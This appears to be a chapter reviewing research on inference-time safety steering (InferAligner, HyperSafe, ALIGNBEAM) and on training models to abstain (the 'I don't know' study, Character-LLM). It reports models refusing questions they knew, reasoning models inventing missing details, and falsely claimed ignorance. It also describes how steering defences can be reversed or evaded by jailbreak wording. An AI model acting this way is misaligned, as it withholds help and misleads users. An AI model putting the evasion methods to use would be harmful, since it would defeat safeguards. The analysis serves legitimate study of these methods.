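Wang and colleagues also tried InferAligner on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. LLaVA's language component descends from LLaMA2, so they took the steering vector from LLaMA2's chat model, which had never processed an image. They wrote 100 harmful instructions that made sense only with a picture. Without InferAligner, LLaVA complied with many of them. With it, both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions refused all 100 and took hardly any longer to answer. The steering vector evidently still worked despite LLaVA's extra training on images.

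A recent comparison suggests that such results depend heavily on the model. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested several defences on five models, but did not test InferAligner. One defence subtracts the average shift that an image causes in the activations. On the smaller LLaVA, at one middle layer, it raised refusals of jailbreak prompts from 15.9% to 61.9%. A random push of the same size left refusals at 15.9%, so the direction mattered. But no defence did best on every model, and directions did not transfer between LLaVA and a model from another family whose activations had the same size, which is consistent with InferAligner's reliance on a sibling model.

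### Why the target's own vector fails

Wang and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned model that can already recognise harmful requests could also steer itself, using the target's own vector for the shift as well as for the gate. Adding the vector did not noticeably reduce harmful answers. Subtracting it did, but the answers became vague or irrelevant, typically scoring between 2.5 and 3.5 on a five-point safety scale. The sibling's vector produced clear refusals.

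Research on refusal in chat models offers a likely explanation. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses, and others have since found several such directions. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) computes one for Llama 3 8B Instruct in essentially the same way as InferAligner, by taking the difference between average activations at the end of harmful and harmless messages. A chat model is about to refuse the harmful messages, so this difference includes the refusal. A base model fine-tuned only on finance has no tendency to refuse, so its vector can mark a request as harmful without triggering a refusal.

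Some models that don't reliably refuse harmful requests may still be able to. Mingjie Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that had become less safe after training on long chains of reasoning. Putting a safety prompt before one model's input cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 29% to 1%, but also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 88% to 77%. Removing neurons linked to reasoning also made the models safer, while removing neurons at random did not. The team concluded that the training had masked the safety mechanisms rather than erased them. They then retrained a few layers of the original model using the pruned one as a guide, without needing a related aligned model. Wang's guess that an unsafe model can often still recognise harm seems sound, but using a related aligned model may not be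 the only way to restore refusals.

In the ablation, Wang and colleagues also subtracted the sibling's vector instead of adding it, and the target model gave more harmful answers. Steering is also reversible in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), where a positive α steers a model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying. InferAligner can therefore protect a service only if its operator controls the computation, since anyone else who has the weights can leave the steering out or reverse it.

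### What the gate may be detecting

The gate learns from 64 AdvBench instructions and 64 TruthfulQA questions, which differ in form as well as harmfulness. AdvBench prompts are mostly commands to write or create something, so a rule that only distinguished commands from questions would sort most of the 128 prompts correctly. The test's plain harmful requests and the requests inside its jailbreaks also came from AdvBench, so a gate that had partly learned AdvBench's style would still have scored well.

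The gate probably detects more than style, because it also worked on the newly written image instructions and stayed closed on the finance, medicine and mathematics tasks. Harmless commands and harmful questions would have been a better test, but Wang and colleagues tested neither separately.

The same gap affects the claim that InferAligner does not make the model less useful. In all three fields, accuracy with InferAligner matched the plain fine-tuned model to the last decimal, as expected if the gate never opened, since a closed gate leaves the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe these tasks as "clearly harmless", so the result provides little evidence about the requests most likely to cause false alarms, such as a doctor asking which dose of a drug is lethal.

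Researchers now test for this more often. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* includes 250 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that methods with fixed thresholds often confuse harmless and harmful inputs because their activations overlap, and can make models refuse even mathematics problems. InferAligner's gate also has a fixed threshold. The mathematics model tested with InferAligner did not show this effect, but Wang and colleagues had trained it on the same kind of problems as those in the test.

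The choice of α is a smaller concern. Wang and colleagues chose it by trying values on about 40 instructions from the harmful test set, so that set was not fully held out. But α is a single number, and they used the same value for nearly every model, including models whose test prompts were not used to choose it. Tuning α is therefore unlikely to explain a drop from 38.4% to zero.

### How much the steering adds

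Because the gate already detects harmful requests, an operator could return a fixed refusal instead of steering the model. The January 2024 preprint of *InferAligner* describes this variant as a fallback for when no aligned sibling model exists. It calls the effect "similar" but gives no figures, and the conference version omits the variant.

Judging by the published numbers, the fixed refusal would probably have done about as well. The finance model on its own gave harmless answers to 61.6% of the harmful requests. If the gate had missed ten requests and the model had treated them like the rest, the chance of all ten answers being harmless would have been below 1% (0.616¹⁰). With InferAligner, none of the 456 answers was harmful, so the gate must have caught nearly every request, and a fixed refusal would have blocked whatever the gate caught. Most of the measured safety therefore comes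 from detection. On this evidence, steering adds a better refusal, because the steered model explains what is wrong with the request, which is the reason Wang and colleagues give for preferring it.

It is doubtful that steering also does less damage than a fixed refusal when the gate opens by mistake, although the model could in principle still answer. In the work on error-correcting basins, steering only the first token of the response was enough to push Llama 3 8B Instruct into refusing a harmless request. InferAligner steers every token, at 12 layers in a 7-billion-parameter model. It targets different models, so false alarms might turn out differently, but the results give no evidence that they would be milder than a fixed refusal.

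*HyperSafe* uses detection alone. For each fine-tuned model, it generates a small network that runs alongside the model and scores each request from the model's activations. HyperSafe refuses harmful requests and passes all others to the unchanged model. This reduced harmful answers to below 1% on every fine-tuned model tested, and average accuracy fell by less than one point. Aliev and colleagues did not compare it with InferAligner, but the result shows that a good detector can keep harmful answers rare without steering.

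On news classification, the LLaMA model's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6% with *HyperSafe*. Requests that pass the detector go to the same model as before, so most of that loss probably came from false alarms that led to refusals on ordinary news stories.

### Steering after InferAligner

Researchers have since tried to loosen InferAligner's requirements and soften its refusals. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) also uses an aligned model to guide an unsafe specialist model, but it mixes the two models' next-token probabilities instead of their activations. It converts tokens between the two vocabularies through plain text, so the aligned model can come from a different model family. But it has to run a second model for every token, whereas InferAligner needs only a few stored vectors.

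The *ALIGNBEAM* results also support Wang's decision not to measure safety by searching for stock refusal phrases. On one set of jailbreaks, the share of a finance model's answers containing such phrases fell from 42.7% to 33.2% under *ALIGNBEAM*, even though the score from a judge model improved, because the guided model phrased its refusals differently.

*ALTSTEER* tries to replace flat refusals with safe and useful alternatives. Other researchers now steer in the opposite direction, to stop chat models from refusing too much. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2026) reports raising compliance on one benchmark of wrongly refused requests from 57.3% to 82.6% with no loss of safety. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) tested several such methods, including the difference between averages that InferAligner uses. The methods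 reduced needless refusals, and the models mostly still refused plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks became considerably more effective, a weakness that ordinary safety tests can miss. InferAligner did well against its ten jailbreaks, but Wang and colleagues chose those in advance. An attacker who knew about the gate could search for wording that keeps it closed, much as BERT-Attack searches for words that change a classifier's label.

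InferAligner is also untested on long inputs, where its gate would still depend on the activation at a single token. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which *Linyang Li* lists with Li as sixth of 14 authors, addresses long inputs through training. It provides a dataset of 17,000 safety examples across ten tasks, averaging 40,900 tokens each. Training on this dataset made models safer with both long and short inputs and preserved their general abilities. Huang and colleagues also found that training on short safety examples alone does not make a model safe with long inputs.

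## Teaching models the limits of what they know: the "I don't know" study and Character-LLM

InferAligner makes a model refuse harmful requests, but a model may also need to decline a harmless question because it doesn't know the answer. Language models often respond to such questions with plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Qinyuan Cheng, Tianxiang Sun and colleagues tried to train a model to admit when it doesn't know and still answer everything else. Cheng and Sun led the study, and Li was seventh of ten authors. The team released the paper in January 2024 and presented it that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

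The study is about a model's knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot. Cheng and colleagues divide a model's responses into four "knowledge quadrants":

| | The model has the knowledge | The model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Its response fits | Known known: it answers correctly | Known unknown: it declines to answer |
| Its response doesn't fit | Unknown known: it declines anyway | Unknown unknown: it gives a wrong answer |

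Their main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of questions in the top row.

### Labelling what a model knows

Nobody can look up what a model knows, so Cheng and colleagues estimated it from repeated answers to the same question. They asked Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A program marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. The training data pairs each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and each unknown question with a fixed refusal that ends "I am not sure what the answer is." The dataset has about 79,000 training questions and 11,313 test questions.

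Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" nine times and "Sydney" once. This accuracy of 0.9 is below the threshold, so the question counts as unknown and the model learns to refuse it. If the threshold were 0.9, the question would count as known and the model would learn to answer "Canberra".

In the test, the trained model responds once. If the question is labeled unknown, a refusal counts as truthful. The correct answer, "Canberra", does too, because the scoring accepts correct answers whatever the label. Only a wrong answer loses the point. If all ten samples had been right, a refusal would also lose it.

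### What the training achieved

Before training, Llama-2-7b-chat almost never replied that it didn't know something. The simplest remedy was a prompt telling it to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. Supervised fine-tuning instead trained it to reproduce the response paired with each question.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses in which a correct answer is preferred to a refusal for known questions, and a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer for unknown ones. In best-of-ten sampling, a second model trained on similar pairs scores ten candidate responses to each question and picks the best. Another method trains the model on the labels from all ten thresholds and puts a confidence level in the prompt, which lets an operator make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

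The table gives results for TriviaQA and for Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that Cheng and colleagues did not use in training. The last row is a baseline that shows what a model would score by refusing every question, which equals the share of questions with the unknown label.

| Method | TriviaQA: right answers | TriviaQA: correct refusals | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: truthful rate |
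|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 61.47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 69.92% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 66.51% |
| Best of ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 67.95% |
| Adjustable confidence | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 72.30% |
| Refusing everything | 0% | 54.95% | 54.95% | 75.35% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much too cautious. It refused to answer 19.24% of the TriviaQA questions even though it knew the answers. Only 45.05% of the questions were labeled as known, so it refused 43% of the questions it knew. It answered about a third of all the questions and got 83% of those right.

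The sharp threshold is a likely cause. The model may have trouble distinguishing a question it gets right nine times out of ten from one it always gets right, but it is trained to give opposite responses to them. Fine-tuning can also change which questions the model can answer, so labels made beforehand may no longer be accurate.

DPO brought back the lost answers, but the model also guessed more. Questions labeled unknown that it answered anyway made up 16.4% of the test, compared with 8.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO score also depends on exact wording, because the program detects refusals by searching for the fixed sentence. Cheng and colleagues had to add a small term to the training objective to keep that sentence intact. Without that term, the truthful rate was 66.14%, slightly below the result from the prompt alone.

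The labels also have to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels made from Mistral's answers, its truthful rate fell from 74.75% to 69.00%, and with labels from Baichuan2 it fell to 61.92%. Another model's labels mark what that model doesn't know, so they teach Llama to refuse questions it could answer and don't consistently link its refusals to its own uncertainty. With the Baichuan2 labels, Llama refused 89% of all questions, including four-fifths of those it could answer.

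A simpler explanation for part of this drop may be that the Mistral and Baichuan2 datasets contained more refusals, since a model trained on more refusals refuses more. A fairer test would have kept the share of refusals equal across datasets. The study's code page, *Say I Dont Know*, provides four datasets, each built for a different model.

### What the truthful rate rewards

On Natural Questions, a model that refused every question would be useless but would still have a truthful rate of 75.35%, three points above the best trained model. The truthful rate gives a correct refusal the same credit as a correct answer, so refusing scores better as more questions are labeled unknown.

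On TriviaQA, the methods that involved training beat the score for refusing every question by 20 to 24 points, so the models had learned something about the limits of their knowledge. This learning probably carries over to Natural Questions too, although the truthful rate doesn't show it. The adjustable model refused 75.5% of the unknown questions there and still answered 15.40% of all questions correctly. If it had refused known questions at the same rate, it would have needed to get about 63% of its attempted answers right, which is unlikely for a model that reliably knew only 24.65% of the answers.

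The problem also affects two of the study's other conclusions. Cheng and colleagues found that a higher threshold makes a model more truthful, but it also gives more questions the unknown label, which raises the score for refusing everything. They also concluded that larger models are better at telling what they know, because Llama-2-70b-chat reached a truthful rate of 80.55% after supervised fine-tuning. But the larger model knew more, answering 57.78% of the questions correctly, twice the share of the 7-billion-parameter model. When it refused, the question had the unknown label 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the smaller model. This comparison slightly disadvantages the larger model, which had fewer unknown questions to find, but it gives no clear sign of better self-knowledge.

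Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a score that avoids rewarding blanket refusal. The instructions state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer when it is more confident than the target and otherwise decline.

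By this measure, the model with supervised fine-tuning does well or badly depending on what a user needs. It gave 28.57 right and 6.00 wrong answers per 100 TriviaQA questions. With a target of 50%, each error subtracts one point and the model scores 22.57. With a target of 90%, each error subtracts nine points and the model scores −25.43, worse than the zero it would get by refusing every question. Cheng and colleagues' labels required ten right answers out of ten, but the trained model was less reliable than that when it chose to answer.

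### Abstention in later models

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also offer an explanation of why models guess. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. They prove that a pre-trained model that fits its data well will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share that appear only once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least about a fifth of them. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score.

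OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model first, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model was still right on fewer than half of the questions it answered. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, while a model that always declined would score 0.

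Other tests use questions that nobody could answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The team tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing details.

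Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models can store more facts, which helps with trivia, but noticing that a question lacks a detail is a different skill.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training for step-by-step reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at abstaining, even on mathematics and science questions. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not improve abstention, which got worse on one dataset. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to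 act on them.

In *AbstentionBench*, a prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped both kinds of model, much as prompting had helped Llama. Reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model guess, since gpt-5-thinking-mini reasons before answering and declined half of the SimpleQA questions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model that lacks an answer can also look it up, and *Linyang Li* lists two 2024 papers on this. *Unified Active Retrieval* (Cheng first author, Li again seventh of ten) trains simple classifiers to decide when a model should search for documents. In *LLatrieval* (Li third of six), the model keeps revising its search until it judges that the documents support an answer.

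*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced HalluQA, a related benchmark of 450 questions designed to make Chinese language models hallucinate. The paper's 11 authors include Qiu and other close colleagues of Li, but not Li.

### How Character-LLM trains a character

*Character-LLM*, an earlier paper, trained models to say they don't know things for a different reason. The models were meant to play particular people convincingly, and a model playing Beethoven shouldn't know about computers. Yunfan Shao led the work, which appeared at EMNLP 2023, and Li was the second of four authors.

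Most role-playing systems describe the character in a prompt. Shao and colleagues instead trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Socrates and Lord Voldemort. They started from a profile, usually the character's Wikipedia page, and gave GPT-3.5 one passage at a time. GPT-3.5 first suggested plausible scenes, such as a harsh music lesson from Beethoven's father, then expanded each into a script with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. The characters averaged about 1,600 scenes each, or 750,000 words, and training took about an hour on eight GPUs.

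LLaMA learned far more in pre-training than any of these characters could know. Shao and colleagues therefore added "protective" scenes, fewer than 100 per character, in which someone keeps asking about things outside the character's life or era and the character responds with confusion. In one test, they asked how to write the quicksort algorithm in Python. The Beethoven model trained without protective scenes answered the question, while the one trained with them replied that it didn't understand. ChatGPT, prompted to play Beethoven, first denied knowing Python but then discussed sorting algorithms. The protective scenes did not need to cover every modern subject, because the models also feigned ignorance when asked new questions.

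### How convincing the characters were

Shao and colleagues tested the characters with 1,307 interview questions, 857 asked singly and 450 in longer conversations. ChatGPT helped write the questions and conducted the longer interviews. GPT-3.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities: memory of the character's life, personality, values, avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have, and staying in character over a long conversation. On everything except values, the trained characters scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna, two prompted models also built on LLaMA 7B. Their overall scores were about level with those of ChatGPT, a much larger model. Shao and colleagues suggest that the trained models' shorter answers may have lowered their scores for values.

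These ratings are weak evidence because GPT-3.5 also wrote the training scenes and may prefer answers that resemble its own writing. No human panel checked the ratings. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard way to evaluate such characters, and they rely heavily on examples.

One of those examples contains a clear error. Asked about his parents, the trained Beethoven says his mother supported him in his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues praise the answer's memories and emotions as closer to those of a real person. But the training scripts are full of invented detail, so a model trained on them has little basis for separating fact from invention. The paper's "hallucination" score might not catch this error, because it concerns knowledge a character shouldn't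 have, not false statements about the character's own life.

Shao and colleagues also warn that an accurate portrayal of a character can be harmful, since Voldemort is vicious and a good imitation of Machiavelli might manipulate people. None of their five ratings measures whether a character would help with a harmful request.

### Real and acted ignorance

The trained Beethoven is pretending when he says he doesn't understand Python. Shao and colleagues describe the training as teaching the model to forget, but they also write, more accurately, that the characters are "pretending to be unaware". Training on fewer than 100 scenes is unlikely to erase LLaMA's knowledge of programming, and the paper doesn't test whether it did. Shao and colleagues themselves warn that attackers could exploit lapses in character to reach the model's full abilities.

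The "I don't know" study tries to make refusals reflect real ignorance by teaching the model to refuse only questions it has failed to answer reliably. The results were mixed. After supervised fine-tuning, 29% of Llama's refusals on TriviaQA were for questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. In those cases, the model falsely said the question was beyond its knowledge, although nobody had asked it to play a role. With labels from Baichuan2, the figure was 41%.

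A user can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart by reading them. Asking the trained model repeatedly wouldn't distinguish them either, because a model that has learned to refuse a question may refuse it every time. The more direct check is to put the question to a copy of the model from before the refusal training, which only someone with access to that copy can do.
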